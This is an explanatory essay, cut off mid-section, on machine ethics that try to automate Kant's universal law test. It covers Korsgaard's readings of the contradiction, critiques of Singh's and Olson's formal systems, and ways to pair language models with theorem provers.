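# Combining language models with formal tests of whether a maxim can be universalized

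## What is a maxim, and what does it mean to test whether everyone could act on it?

Machine ethics is the field of computer science that tries to build programs that can judge whether an action is right or wrong. Some researchers have based such programs on a rule from the German philosopher Immanuel Kant's *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), which says to act only on a principle that you could will everyone to act on. The rule appeals to programmers because it is closer to a procedure, which a computer can run, than to a list of forbidden acts. A few programs already run it in formal logic, but only on examples that people have written out by hand. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, can take in an ordinary description of a situation, so they are an obvious candidate for writing out the examples instead. How much work that involves depends on what the test requires,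 most of which the one-sentence version of the rule leaves out.

### The rule and the maxim

Kant called the principle a person acts on a maxim. His rule, which philosophers call the Formula of Universal Law, is to act only on a maxim of which you can "at the same time will that it become a universal law". For Kant, willing a result is stronger than wishing for it, because it commits a person to bringing the result about and so to using the means that achieve it. A "universal law" is something like a law of nature. To test a maxim, the person imagines a "universalized world" in which everyone to whom the maxim applies acts on it without exception.

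The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Kant's Moral Philosophy* gives the form of a maxim as "I will A in C in order to realize or produce E", where A is a type of act, C a type of circumstance and E an end, or goal. An example is "when I am short of cash, I will falsely promise to repay a loan, to get some easy money".

The goal matters as much as the act. A murderer and a surgeon may both cut into someone with a knife, and we could not tell them apart if we judged only the cutting. So we cannot identify a person's maxim from their behavior alone. Kant warned that moral worth depends on inner principles that no one sees, and that even strenuous self-examination may miss the real motive. How to describe an act correctly is also disputed.

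### The false promise

Kant's best-known example concerns a man who needs to borrow money. He knows that he will not be able to repay it, and that nobody will lend to him unless he firmly promises to repay by a certain date. He considers making the promise anyway.

His maxim is that when he believes he is in financial trouble, he will promise to repay money, knowing that he won't, in order to get a loan. He then imagines a world where everyone who believes they are in financial trouble makes the same false promise. Since this happens with the regularity of a natural law, everyone knows about it. A lender who hears such a promise has no reason to believe it, would laugh at it "as vain pretense", as Kant puts it, and would refuse the loan. If the man keeps his original plan in that world, he is relying on a promise to get him money while also willing that such promises get nobody any money.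 He cannot will both, so he may not act on the maxim.

The contradiction lies in the man's plan to use a promise in a world without promises. Hegel objected, about a similar example of Kant's, that a world where the practice in question does not exist is not contradictory. That is true, but it does not address the man's plan.

The argument also doesn't depend on predicting the lie's effects. One more lie will leave the institution of promising intact, and the man need not suppose otherwise. Kant separately considers whether lying is prudent. A liar may lose a reputation worth more than the loan, or he may get away with it, but neither outcome affects the test.

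The test does need some knowledge of how lending works. In *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*, Olson (2026) spelled out three facts behind the verdict: somebody else also wants money, a promise brings in money only if the other party believes it, and people believe such promises only if others do not break them. None of these is a moral claim, so a program could reach the verdict without a premise that lying is wrong. But somebody has to supply the facts and word them well. As Olson formalizes the third, a single false promise anywhere ends all belief in promises, whereas real lending survives many defaults.

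### What kind of contradiction?

Kant's wording leaves open what contradicts what when a maxim fails the test. Korsgaard (1985), in *Kant's Formula of Universal Law*, sorted the existing answers into three readings and defended the practical one.

On the logical reading, the act becomes inconceivable in a world where everyone acts on the maxim. This fits the false promise well, because if everyone made false promises, promising would no longer exist, and we would have to picture people making promises in a world without promises. The reading has trouble with acts that don't depend on a convention. Korsgaard, adapting an example by the philosopher Paul Dietrichson, considers a mother who kills babies that cry more than average so that she can sleep. A world where every mother does this is horrible but easy to conceive, because killing remains possible however common it becomes.

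On the teleological reading, a maxim has to fit a natural order in which instincts and types of action have purposes. In Kant's argument against suicide, for example, self-love has the function of preserving life, so a law by which self-love ends life would make the instinct work against its function. Korsgaard objects that a person contemplating suicide is not committed to that function and can consistently will away both the function and the instinct.

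On the practical reading, a maxim fails the test if the act would no longer achieve the maxim's goal once everyone acted on it. For example, cheating on an entrance exam gets someone into a school only because most candidates are honest. If everyone cheated, the school would drop the exam and select students some other way, so cheating would no longer get anyone in. Korsgaard thinks that, in general, the test rules out acts that work only as long as they are exceptional. She also argues that this is a contradiction in Kant's own sense, since he held that whoever wills an end wills the necessary means. The cheat wills cheating as a means of getting in while also willing a world where it wouldn't work.

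The logical and practical readings are easy to confuse, because a practice that no longer exists can't serve anyone's purpose either. The example of helping the poor shows the difference. The philosopher F. H. Bradley complained that if everyone helped the poor, there would be no poor left to help, so charity would destroy itself just as theft does. A defender of the logical reading has to reword the maxim to avoid this objection. The practical reading avoids it without rewording, because the goal was to relieve poverty, and that goal is met in a world without poverty.

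Singh (2022), in *Automated Kantian Ethics*, and Olson both built the practical reading into their logic. It is probably the best choice for a program, because whether the act still brings about the goal is a fairly definite question. It has gaps, though. Korsgaard can handle a job applicant who murders a rival, because wanting the job includes wanting to live to keep it, and in the universalized world the next applicant murders the winner. She admits that killing out of hatred is harder, since the killer wants the victim dead and universal practice does nothing to prevent that. Kleingeld (2023), in *A Defense and Development of the Volitional Self-Contradiction Interpretation*, adds the maxim of killing a few people without their consent whenever this saves a larger number. If everyone acted on it, even more lives would be saved, so universal practice would serve the goal.

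Kleingeld prefers a different reading, on which the contradiction is between willing to act on the maxim and willing, at the same time, that it be a universal law. Her later version adds that every finite rational being wills the means to its own present and future ends. Someone who wills a law of killing out of hatred wills that others may kill him, which would deprive him of those means, and so he contradicts himself. The maxim therefore passes on one respectable reading, the practical one, and fails on another. A program that computes the practical reading correctly would still permit killing out of hatred.

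### Contradiction in conception and contradiction in the will

Some maxims fail the test even though their goals would still be achievable if everyone acted on them. Kant describes a comfortable man who sees others in hardship and decides it is none of his business. Kant concedes that a world of such people "could well subsist". But the man cannot will that world, because he may one day need help himself, and willing it would mean giving up any hope of that help.

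Philosophers say that the false promise involves a contradiction in conception and the refusal to help involves a contradiction in the will. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a contradiction in conception yields a perfect duty, which allows no exceptions for convenience, in this case a duty never to make a false promise. A contradiction in the will yields an imperfect duty, here to help others sometimes and to some extent.

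Korsgaard explains the difference by asking which purpose fails. The false promiser's own goal, getting the loan, is part of his maxim. Universal indifference defeats a goal that is not in the indifferent man's maxim but comes with having a will in the first place. Korsgaard suggests two such goals, the ability to pursue one's ends effectively and the freedom to adopt new ones, but does not go further. Kleingeld argues that because we cannot predict our future ends, we must will the means to whatever they turn out to be. Olson uses a simpler goal, staying alive, together with the premise that everyone needs somebody's help to do so. These answers overlap but are different premises, and a program cannot determine which one to use from the maxim or the facts of the case. This half of the test therefore needs a philosophical premise as input.

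### Why this is not the Golden Rule, or a warning about bad results

The Golden Rule tells people to treat others as they would want others to treat them. In a footnote, Kant rejected it as a substitute for his own test. He objected that the rule contains no duties to oneself, that a convicted criminal could use it to argue against the judge, and that many people would gladly give up all claim to help if this excused them from helping others. The last objection best shows how the two tests differ. A proudly self-reliant person who wants no help can ignore everyone in need and still pass the Golden Rule, because the rule depends on what that person happens to want. Kant's test depends on what a person *can* will without contradiction, which is not supposed to vary with taste.

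It is easier to confuse the test with a check for bad results, because "what if everybody did that?" sounds like a question about consequences. John Stuart Mill took it as one. Korsgaard quotes his charge that Kant never finds a contradiction and shows only that universal adoption of an immoral rule would have consequences nobody would choose. She objects to calling such consequences contradictions by defining a rational being as one that opposes them, because Kant wanted to derive morality from rationality and this definition already assumes morality.

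The two questions can also have different answers. Universal killing out of hatred would be a catastrophe, yet it produces no practical contradiction. Kant thought that a world where nobody helps anybody might well be better than one where people chatter about kindness and cheat each other when they can, but the maxim of not helping still fails the test. So applying the test to lying requires showing that the liar's own goal would fail, or that the liar would be willing the loss of something every agent needs, and not just that society would fall apart if everyone lied.

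### The technical pieces

A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict what text comes next, then trained further to answer questions and follow instructions. It handles ordinary wording well, but the way it is built doesn't guarantee that its conclusions follow from its premises.

A theorem prover does offer that guarantee, because it derives conclusions from formal premises by fixed rules and checks every step. Singh used a prover called Isabelle, which can also list the facts that a proof relied on. A reader can then inspect those facts, but the prover cannot check whether they are true.

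A model finder searches for a situation in which all the formulas in a given set are true. If it finds one, the formulas are consistent. Consistency matters because in standard logic anything follows from contradictory premises, including the claim that some harmless act is wrong. Singh ran a model finder called Nitpick to confirm that adding Kant's rule did not make the logic inconsistent.

Deontic logic is logic with operators for obligation, permission and prohibition. The version Singh chose can express that an act is obligatory in a given context, which suits rules about how to act in particular circumstances.

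Autoformalization is the automatic translation of ordinary language into formulas, which researchers now mostly do with language models. The survey *Autoformalization in the Era of Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes whether a formula is well formed, so that the checking program accepts it, from whether it is faithful to the meaning of the original sentence. Software can check automatically whether a formula is well formed, but faithfulness is much harder to define. *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* (Brunello, Curaba and colleagues, 2026) shows why with the sentence "Every student passed some exam". One formula relates students to exams, another treats "passed some exam" as a single property, and a third includes grades. All are defensible, but only some make it possible to specify later which exam a student passed. A formula also doesn't fix the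 meaning of its own symbols, so the prover treats it the same way if "FalsePromise" is replaced with "P1" throughout.

### Four steps

Suppose a program receives a description in which Lena, who is behind on her rent, asks a colleague for 300 euros and says she will pay it back on Friday, though she knows she can't. Any automated version of Kant's test must process this description in four steps.

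1. Describe the situation as a maxim. The colleague, the sum and the Friday all appear in the story, and something has to decide which of them belong in Lena's principle.
2. Supply the facts, such as that people lend on a promise only when they believe it.
3. Put the maxim and the facts into a form that allows the test, either as formulas for a theorem prover or as a sufficiently exact question for a language model.
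4. Reach a verdict by working out whether Lena's goal, or anything she must will as an agent, would fail if everyone acted as she does.

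## What can purely symbolic Kantian systems judge, and what must people prepare for them?

The simplest Kantian program would only check a maxim for a contradiction. Such a test can sort actions into forbidden, permissible and obligatory, but *Deontological Machine Ethics* (Powers, 2005) warns that it "may be vacuous", because it might forbid only maxims that obviously contradict themselves. Lena's maxim doesn't obviously contradict itself, since people often promise to repay loans they can't repay. A program will find nothing inconsistent in the plan until somebody adds the premise that lenders stop lending when they stop believing promises. Powers suggested supplementing the test with "buttressing" rules. These rules let the test forbid more, but its verdicts then depend partly on what people have added, and a program's author could get almost any verdict by choosing the right rules.

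*Prospects for a Kantian Machine* (Powers, 2006) distinguishes three designs. The first deduces what to do directly from the facts and checks only for consistency. The second uses nonmonotonic logic, in which new information can cancel an earlier conclusion, because commonsense rules usually have exceptions. The third treats an agent's maxims as a system and adds each new maxim roughly as a person revises their beliefs. According to *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* (Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi, 2020), these remained abstract proposals without an implementation, and it was unclear how the third would update its system of maxims. The paper does mention a version of Kant's rule in answer set programming, a kind of logic programming that handles exceptions well.

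In *A Formalization of Kant’s Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative*, Bentzen and Lindner (2018) described the universal law test as in effect an open problem and formalized a different rule of Kant's, which forbids treating a person merely as a means. Their program works on a causal model that somebody writes by hand, listing the available actions, their consequences, the agent's goals, and who gains or loses from each. In one example, Bob gives Alice flowers because Celia will be happy to see Alice so pleased. The program forbids this, since Alice's happiness isn't one of Bob's goals. If we add it to his goals and change nothing else, the program permits the gift. The program applies its rule correctly both times, so the soundness of its verdict depends on whether the person who entered Bob's goals got them right.

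### Singh's definitions

Singh produced a working version of the universal law test in 2022. The starting point was a deontic logic by Carmo and Jones. Other researchers had already implemented this logic in Isabelle, and Singh added Kant's rule in about 100 lines of code. Formulas are true or false at "worlds", which are just different ways things could be, and a maxim is a triple (C, A, G) of circumstances, act and goal. The rule needs four definitions:

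- A person s *wills* a maxim if s does A at every world where C holds.
- A maxim is *effective* for s if G is true when s wills the maxim and false when s does not.
- A maxim is *not universalizable* if, once everyone wills it, it is not effective for s.
- A maxim is *well-formed* if the circumstances do not already contain the act or the goal. In symbols, Singh requires both ¬(C → G) and ¬(C → A(s)) at every world.

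The rule itself is that a well-formed maxim is prohibited if it is not universalizable.

In a world where everyone wills the maxim, s wills it too, so the maxim is "effective" there exactly when G is true. The test is therefore whether the goal fails when everyone acts on the maxim, which is the practical contradiction that Singh wanted. But the definition of "effective" doesn't mention causes. If a hobbyist tries to square the circle with ruler and compass, which is mathematically impossible, the maxim is not universalizable by Singh's definition, even though the goal would fail whether or not anybody else tried.

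Singh restricted the rule to well-formed maxims after finding that the unrestricted rule made the logic inconsistent. The restriction should exclude maxims like "When I eat breakfast, I will eat breakfast to eat breakfast", which can't guide anyone's action.

### Lying, joking and the murderer at the door

Singh tried the system on two old disputes about Kant and lying. One is whether his prohibition on lies covers jokes. In the other, a murderer knocks at your door and asks for his victim, who is in your house, and you could save her by saying that she is out. For each example Singh wrote in a description of the maxim and some general facts:

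| Example | What Singh supplied |
|---|---|
| Lying | The act is knowingly saying something false. The goal requires somebody to believe it. If everyone says the same false thing, nobody believes it (the "convention of trust"). |
| Joking | The act is knowingly saying something false. The goal does not require anybody to believe it. The convention of trust holds here too. |
| Murderer at the door | Protecting the victim requires the murderer to believe that she is not home. People do not believe a statement that they take to be a lie (the "convention of belief"). Once a maxim is universal, anyone who thinks that you believe yourself to be in its circumstances expects you to act on it (the "universalizability assumption"). |

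All three examples also assume that the maxims are well-formed and that the circumstances hold at every world.

In the intended argument about lying, if everyone tells the lie, then by the convention of trust nobody believes it. The liar's goal requires belief, so it cannot be achieved and the lie is prohibited. A joke can also be false, but it is meant to amuse, and people can enjoy it without believing it. Singh took this distinction from Korsgaard. The convention of trust covers one statement at a time, so the argument is about a world where everyone tells the same lie, but people who shared a maxim of lying would presumably tell different ones.

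The case of the murderer is harder because, if everyone lied to murderers, it seems that they would ignore what people told them and search the house. Korsgaard answers that this murderer is hiding his intentions and must assume you haven't guessed them. He may know that everyone lies to murderers, but he thinks you take him for an ordinary caller, so he has no reason to expect a lie. The lie therefore still works, and the maxim passes. Korsgaard accepts that the argument doesn't cover a murderer who announces his plans, and says that you should then refuse to answer. A philosopher had to work out that the relevant maxim was about lying to a liar before the program could judge the case.

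The facts Isabelle lists for each proof show that the prover did not use these arguments. The printed proof that lying is prohibited cites the form of the maxim, its well-formedness, and the assumption that the circumstances hold, but not the definition of a lie or the convention of trust. In a code comment on the murderer proof, Singh notes that the commonsense assumptions are too weak to prohibit lying to a liar and that the proof does not use them.

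The problem with the lying proof is the definition of well-formedness. In ordinary logic, "if C then G" is false only when C is true and G is false, so a formula that requires ¬(C → G) at every world requires the circumstances C to hold everywhere and the goal G to hold nowhere. The definition also requires that the person never performs the act. Singh presumably meant only that the circumstances shouldn't guarantee the goal or the act. But under the printed definition, nobody ever acts on a well-formed maxim, so there is no world in which everyone does. This makes the statement "if everyone wills it, it is not effective" trivially true, so every well-formed maxim is prohibited.

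The same reasoning also prohibits the joking maxim, because Singh assumes that it is well-formed. If "permissible" means "not prohibited", the assumptions behind the proof that joking is permissible must contradict each other, and the proof establishes nothing. The consistency check that Singh reports covers Kant's rule but not the extra assumptions for each example.

A weaker definition of well-formedness could repair the argument about lying. If it required only that C can hold without G and without the act, the prohibition would follow from the definition of a lie and the convention of trust, as Singh intended, but someone would have to repeat the consistency check for the changed rule. The argument about the joke would need more than this change, because the rule prohibits maxims that fail the test but does not establish that maxims that pass are permissible.

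### The eight tests

Singh also compared the system with two alternatives. The control was the plain deontic logic with no Kantian rule. The other was a formalization that Moshe Kroy published in 1976 but never implemented, which Singh programmed in Isabelle. Its central idea is that if an act is permissible for one person, it is permissible for everyone. Olson considers this closer to a Golden Rule than to Kant's test.

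The comparison used eight properties that Singh says a formalization of Kant should have. The plain logic had none of them. Kroy's version had two: its rule adds something that the plain logic could not prove, and its obligations apply to everyone alike. Singh's version had all eight. In addition to those two properties, it never produces contradictory obligations, and an obligation to do two things together is equivalent to an obligation to do each. It also prohibits acts that cannot be universal, represents maxims as well as acts, and can prohibit both acts that depend on a convention, such as promising, and natural acts, such as killing.

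The result shows that Kroy's version leaves out much of what philosophers mean by the test, above all the agent's goal. But it is weak evidence that Singh's program judges well, because Singh chose the properties and checked the formalization against them while writing it. Two of the eight properties concern whether the system *can* prohibit a certain kind of act, and none checks that a harmless maxim is judged permissible. Such a check would probably have exposed the problem with well-formedness.

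### Olson's logic

Olson represents causes directly in a logic called the Formula of the Universal Law Logic, or FULL. `Does(a, b)` means that agent a performs action b, `Wills(a, φ)` that a wills φ to be true, and `Causes(φ, ψ)` that doing φ brings about ψ. A maxim has the form `For(act, purpose)`. In the main example, Karli makes a false promise to her friend Jan to get money to travel:

`For(Does(karli, falsePromise(jan)), HasTravelMoney(karli))`

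Olson left circumstances out of this form because people can add them to a maxim until it passes. That worry is reasonable, but the omission makes the universal law cruder. Kant's version covers people who believe they are in financial trouble, whereas Olson's covers everyone who wills to have travel money, including people who could pay from their savings.

A transformation called UL produces the law by replacing names with variables. The agent and anything named in the purpose become "every", and names that occur only in the act become "some". Karli is the agent and Jan occurs only in the act, so the result is:

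`∀a₁: Wills(a₁, HasTravelMoney(a₁)) → ∃a₂: Does(a₁, falsePromise(a₂))`

In words, everyone who wills to have travel money makes a false promise to somebody. A computer can carry out this step without judgment, but only because the step generalizes over names and leaves the descriptions unchanged. Whoever chose the predicate `HasTravelMoney` already decided whether the law should be about travel money, money in general or any kind of favor.

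FULL then takes the background facts and adds two assumptions, that Karli wills the universal law and that she wills her own maxim. The maxim is permissible if and only if no contradiction follows. Four rules about willing do most of the work in the proofs:

- Nobody wills something and also wills its opposite.
- Whoever wills something also wills whatever follows from it.
- Acting on a maxim means performing the act and willing the purpose.
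- Acting on a maxim means that the act is a cause of the purpose.

Another rule is that willing anything requires certain other things to be true, and Olson commits to one, that the agent is alive.

Unlike Singh's rule, Olson's runs in both directions, so it can declare a maxim permissible. This is harder than prohibiting one, because a prover needs to find only one contradiction to prohibit a maxim, while permitting it requires showing that no contradiction exists. No general method can always show this for a logic with such unrestricted quantifiers, though a model finder sometimes can. By default, Olson also treats a maxim as not permissible if it cannot be proved permissible. A program that applied this default whenever its search ran out of time would forbid some harmless maxims just because they were hard to check.

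### Karli's promise

The proof against Karli uses the three facts about lending behind the false-promise verdict, which Olson labels B1 to B3 and writes as formulas:

- **B1:** `∃a₁: a₁ ≠ karli ∧ Wills(a₁, HasTravelMoney(a₁))`. Somebody else also wills to have travel money.
- **B2:** `∀a₁, a₂: Causes(Does(a₁, promise(a₂)), HasTravelMoney(a₁)) → BelievesPromise(a₂, promise(a₂))`. A promise brings in travel money only if the other person believes it.
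- **B3:** `∀a₂: BelievesPromise(a₂, promise(a₂)) → ∀a₃, a₄: ¬Does(a₃, falsePromise(a₄))`. People believe such promises only if nobody makes false ones.

Olson derives the contradiction in a written proof, which goes as follows.

1. Karli wills the universal law. By B1 somebody else wills to have travel money, so she wills a world where somebody makes a false promise.
2. By B3, nobody in that world believes promises to repay.
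3. By B2, promises there do not bring in travel money. Karli's false promise is a kind of promise, so she wills that it will not get her the money.
4. Karli also wills her own maxim, and so she wills that her false promise *will* get her the money.
5. Nobody can will both, so the maxim is impermissible.

Every step follows, but B3 is so strong that the proof doesn't need the universal law. When Karli wills her maxim, she wills that she makes a false promise. By B3, that one promise ends all belief in promises, and by B2 it then can't get her any money. Her maxim requires the promise to get her the money, so she contradicts herself before anybody else acts. FULL therefore rejects Karli's plan because it could not work even once, whereas Kant's point was that a false promise can work as an exception.

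Promising survives occasional broken promises, but a logic limited to "all" and "some" can't express this. Olson credits Powers with noticing the underlying difficulty and plans to add quantifiers for "few" and "most". If B3 said that people stop believing promises when *most* people make false ones, Karli's lie alone wouldn't end that belief, and she would contradict herself only by willing that everyone do the same. B1 would also have to change for that proof to work, because one other person who wants travel money would no longer be enough.

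### Murder and refusing to help

In the second example, adapted from Korsgaard's murderous job applicant, Karli murders Jan, the other candidate, to be hired over Jan and hold the job securely. The contradiction here depends on the universal law. Olson supplies the premises that murdering rivals gets you a secure job only if nobody murders you, and that somebody else wills to be hired over Karli for the same job. If everyone who wills to be hired over a rival murders that rival, this other person murders Karli, so her murder of Jan doesn't get her a secure job. Karli therefore wills both that the murder gets her a secure job and that it doesn't.

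Olson defends the premise about another rival on the ground that Karli can never be certain that no one else wants the job. That is true, but it shows only that such a person might exist, and the formula requires that one does. B1 in the promising example has the same defense and the same weakness. The stronger claim is nearly always true for jobs and money, so the weakness would matter more for an unusual goal that perhaps nobody else has.

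Olson also returns to the surgeon who cuts into a willing patient to save the patient's life. Surgery still saves lives if every surgeon operates for this reason, so Olson concludes that the maxim is permissible, although the act would break a simple rule against causing harm. The argument is plausible, but Olson gives it in prose and does not supply background facts or formally show that they are consistent.

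The third proof concerns refusing to help anyone in order to have time for leisure. Its premises are that everyone wills leisure time and that nobody stays alive without help from someone else, which Olson justifies by pointing to infancy and illness. If everyone who wills leisure helps nobody, then nobody helps Karli, so she wills a world where she is not alive. But willing anything requires being alive. FULL can classify this as a contradiction in the will and the other two examples as contradictions in conception. Singh's system doesn't make this distinction.

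Olson derives from this result that Karli must help somebody, but the theorem is literally that Karli must help someone *in order to have leisure time*. FULL defines an act as obligatory for a purpose when omitting it for that purpose is impermissible, so the purpose carries over unchanged. Kant's duty to help others has nothing to do with the helper's leisure. Olson built purposes into FULL to distinguish right acts done for the right reasons from right acts done for the wrong ones, but the English version of this theorem omits the purpose, which is a wrong reason.

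### What someone has to write first

Singh and Olson work through six examples between them. In each, the person who wanted the verdict also wrote the maxim, chose the facts and named the symbols. Neither tested the system on situations that someone else had described, so there is no error rate. The examples do show that a formal system can derive a Kantian verdict without a premise that states it. Someone would have to do three more things before such a system could judge Lena's request for 300 euros.

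**The maxim.** FULL accepts a maxim as `For(act, purpose)` and Singh's program accepts it as a triple, but neither can derive these forms from the story. Lena is deceiving a colleague, borrowing money, and trying to keep her apartment, and each description could go into the formula. Turning the maxim into a universal law can't correct a badly chosen description, because the description stays the same.

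People must supply the relevant facts. Karli's B1 and B2 cover only travel money, not rent, so Lena needs her own versions. Singh describes the required facts as few and uncontroversial. Most are uncontroversial, but someone still has to find the two or three that matter among everything that is true about lending, which is much easier for a person who already knows how the argument should go. FULL gives no warning when a fact is missing. If nobody supplies a premise about belief in promises, no contradiction follows from Lena's maxim, and it is permissible by Olson's rule.

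**The link from words to symbols.** Karli's maxim contains `falsePromise`, B2 is about `promise`, and the proof connects them only because Olson declared false promises to be a kind of promise. If somebody called Lena's act `borrowDishonestly` without declaring it a kind of promise, the meaning would be much the same to an English speaker, but B2 and B3 would no longer apply, and FULL would again permit the act.

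Both authors acknowledge most of this. Singh writes that practical use would require an "input parser" to translate moral dilemmas into the logic, and a component to turn the verdict back into advice. The example is a military drone deciding whether to bomb a weapons factory next to a hospital. The parser would have to turn this into a maxim about bombing a factory in wartime to shorten the war, and include the fact that the factory is beside a hospital. Singh regards choosing what to include as a central difficulty in Kantian ethics, since it depends on which circumstances are morally relevant, and suggests approaching it with rules of thumb about "moral closeness" or with machine learning.

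Olson likewise says that FULL assumes that maxims have already been formulated. Olson calls this "a sincere limitation" because a true but unsuitable description of an act, such as describing a murder as the destruction of some cells, could make it permissible. Following the philosophers Barbara Herman and Onora O'Neill, Olson adds that choosing the description probably still takes moral judgment, so FULL may reduce the moral intuition people have to supply without eliminating it.

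## How can a language model and a logical test divide the work?

Singh's missing input parser is the obvious job for a language model, but there are other ways to combine the two. The model could run the whole test itself, answer a factual question that comes out of the logic, or take turns with a theorem prover until a proof succeeds. The designs differ in who makes each judgment:

| Design | Who states the maxim? | Who supplies the facts? | Who reaches the verdict? |
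|---|---|---|---|
| Model only | Language model | Language model, often without stating them | Language model |
| Extract, then prove | Language model | Language model | Theorem prover |
| Derive a question, then answer it | People, in the published version | A learned model, by answering the question | A fixed rule applied to the answer |
| Refinement loop | Language model | Language model, with revisions after failed proofs | Theorem prover |

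In all four, people choose which version of Kant's test to run.

### The model does everything

In the simplest design, the user writes a prompt that describes a situation, explains the universal law test, and asks the model to state the maxim, imagine everyone acting on it and give a verdict. Some proposals for AI ethics come close to this. Sanwoolu suggests using the categorical imperative, Kant's basic moral principle, to guide the creation of maxims for AI systems and to test whether they can be universalized. *Unpacking the Ethical Value Alignment in Big Models* (2023) replaces the person in Kant's rule with AI and looks for contradictions in conception and in the will.

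A model that works in ordinary language doesn't depend on matching symbols, so it can't miss a contradiction just because somebody wrote `borrowDishonestly` instead of `falsePromise`. It can also reason with "most people" and "usually", which Olson's logic can't express. But nothing guarantees that its verdict follows from its reasons. Its training text says many times that false promises are wrong, so when asked about Lena's request for 300 euros, it could write an argument about universal practice to fit that conclusion.

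Researchers can still use logic afterwards to compare a model's answers with one another. In *Incoherent by Design?*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) gave three fairly small open models sets of three prompts about the same situation. The models had to answer from one school of ethics at a time, such as deontology, which judges acts by rules. Human annotators and agents running on Google's Gemini translated the answers into modal logic, a family of logics that includes deontic logic. The researchers then compared the answers in each set in pairs and found contradictions in up to 78% of the pairs, depending on the school and the scenario. Larger models may do better, and the prompts in a set stressed slightly different moral tensions, so some of the disagreement may be reasonable. For Kant's test, though, agreement between answers is a weak requirement, because a model that approved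 of every false promise would also be consistent.

### The model extracts and a prover decides

*DeonticBench* (2026) describes a common two-stage method for making a language model's reasoning more reliable, in which the model translates a text into a symbolic program and a separate solver runs it. *Know Your Limits* (2026) examines language models in both roles, as solvers and as translators, in law. For Kant's test, the model would write the maxim and the facts in symbolic form, and the separate solver would look for a contradiction.

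Suppose a freelance translator, Mara, misses a deadline because she accepted too much other work. She tells the client that she was ill, so that she can keep the contract. From this description, a language model might write the maxim "When I am late and was not ill, I will tell the client that I was ill, in order to keep the contract". It would also have to define some symbols:

- `Late(x)`: x is late with the work and was not ill.
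- `SaysIll(x)`: x tells the client that she was ill.
- `Believed(x)`: the client believes x's excuse.
- `Works(x)`: the excuse keeps x the contract.

The proof needs two facts. F1 is that the excuse saves someone's contract only if the client believes it. F2 is that clients stop believing the excuse if everyone who is late without having been ill claims illness.

| Line | Formula | Where it comes from | Can a prover check it? |
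|---|---|---|---|
| M | `(Late, SaysIll, Works)` | The model, from the story | No |
| F1 | `∀x: Works(x) → Believed(x)` | The model, from general knowledge | No |
| F2 | `(∀x: Late(x) → SaysIll(x)) → ∀x: ¬Believed(x)` | The model, from general knowledge | No |
| 1 | `∀x: Late(x) → SaysIll(x)` | M as a universal law | Yes, by a fixed rule |
| 2 | `Works(mara)` | M as Mara's own plan | Yes, by a fixed rule |
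| 3 | `∀x: ¬Believed(x)` | 1 and F2 | Yes |
| 4 | `¬Believed(mara)` | 3 | Yes |
| 5 | `¬Works(mara)` | 4 and F1 | Yes |
| 6 | Contradiction | 2 and 5 | Yes |

Mara's maxim is impermissible on the practical reading because she would be willing a world where her excuse both does and doesn't let her keep the contract.

If we take out line 1, the other assumptions should be consistent, and a model finder can check that they are. Suppose two freelancers are both late without having been ill. Mara claims illness, her client believes her, and she keeps the contract, while the other freelancer admits to taking on too much work. F1 and F2 both hold in this world, so Mara's lie can succeed as an exception, and the contradiction appears only when everyone does the same. Olson's proof about Karli would fail this check, because her false promise could not work even once.

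A prover can't check the lines the model wrote, and these are easy to get wrong. F2 depends on how often late freelancers really are ill, even though it looks like common sense. If seven in ten were ill and the other three always claimed to be, the excuse would be true seven times out of ten, and a client who knew this might well go on believing it. F2 would then be false and the proof against Mara would fail, although few people would find her lie more acceptable.

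The meaning of `Late` also matters. Suppose another freelancer, Ben, really was ill and tells his client so in order to keep the contract. His maxim needs a different symbol for its circumstances, because it covers only people who were ill. If the model used `Late` for anyone who misses a deadline, Ben's maxim would have the same formula as Mara's, and the prover would reject it by the same six lines, each of them still valid.

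### What people have built so far

As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published a system that uses a language model to turn an ordinary description into a maxim and then proves whether that maxim could be a universal law. Singh and Olson both left the step from description to maxim for later work. Several systems divide the work in a similar way for other purposes.

One is *ABDA-NL* (2026), a program for exploring arguments in which a symbolic engine determines which conclusions the arguments support. When a user describes a new fact or rule in plain English, a language model proposes a formal version of it. The model also answers questions about a scenario, with instructions in its prompt to repeat the engine's conclusions and quote its sources word for word. A server then compares each quotation with the source, returns a faulty answer to the model once, and shows the user a short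 notice if the second attempt fails. Users can see what the model contributed and can edit a scenario without it. A Kantian program could likewise show a person Mara's maxim and F2 before the prover runs.

*Principles2Plan* (2025) also keeps a person involved. A language model drafts specific ethical rules from broad principles such as beneficence, the user helps refine them, and a planning program for robots takes the rules into account. The paper includes the user because interpreting such principles in a real situation depends on context and is often controversial.

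The closest relative comes from Google DeepMind. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, had a language model extract moral dilemmas from four nineteenth-century novels. For each dilemma the model wrote three formulas: a premise P about the situation and two duties, D₁ and D₂. A solver called Z3 then checked three conditions:

- P and D₁ can be true together.
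- P and D₂ can be true together.
- P, D₁ and D₂ cannot all be true together.

In a dilemma that meets all three conditions, a person can fulfill either duty but not both. Of 185 candidates, 156 passed. The check helps remove dilemmas with an easy compromise, but De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues point out that Z3 checks the model's formulas, not the story. If the model overlooks a way out that the novel leaves open, the formulas still conflict.

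Z3 also doesn't determine which duty should win. The researchers left that to a smaller model, which they trained by having it argue about the dilemmas and judge its own arguments. On a separate set of ambiguous moral scenarios, reversing the order of the options changed the model's verdict in 14.3% of cases before training and 6.6% after. But its accuracy at identifying the morals of fables fell from 56.5% to 53.4%. In the extract-then-prove design, the prover also reaches the verdict, so the choice between duties would not be left to a model, but the result would depend just as much on the language model's formulas.

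### Logic derives a question and a model answers it

Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021) reverse the order in *Taking Principles Seriously*. They first use logic to derive a question about the world, then use a learned model to answer it. They had in mind machine learning in general, together with surveys and other observations, but a language model is now a natural candidate for answering the question.

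Kim and colleagues choose this order because of the gap between "is" and "ought", which they take to mean that no valid argument leads from purely factual premises to a moral conclusion. A system that learns its ethics from what people do will also learn their prejudices, as happened when Twitter users taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post racist messages. Training on the opinions of professional ethicists doesn't solve the problem, because research has found that irrelevant factors sway their judgments too. So Kim and colleagues want the moral principles to come from philosophy and only the facts to come from data.

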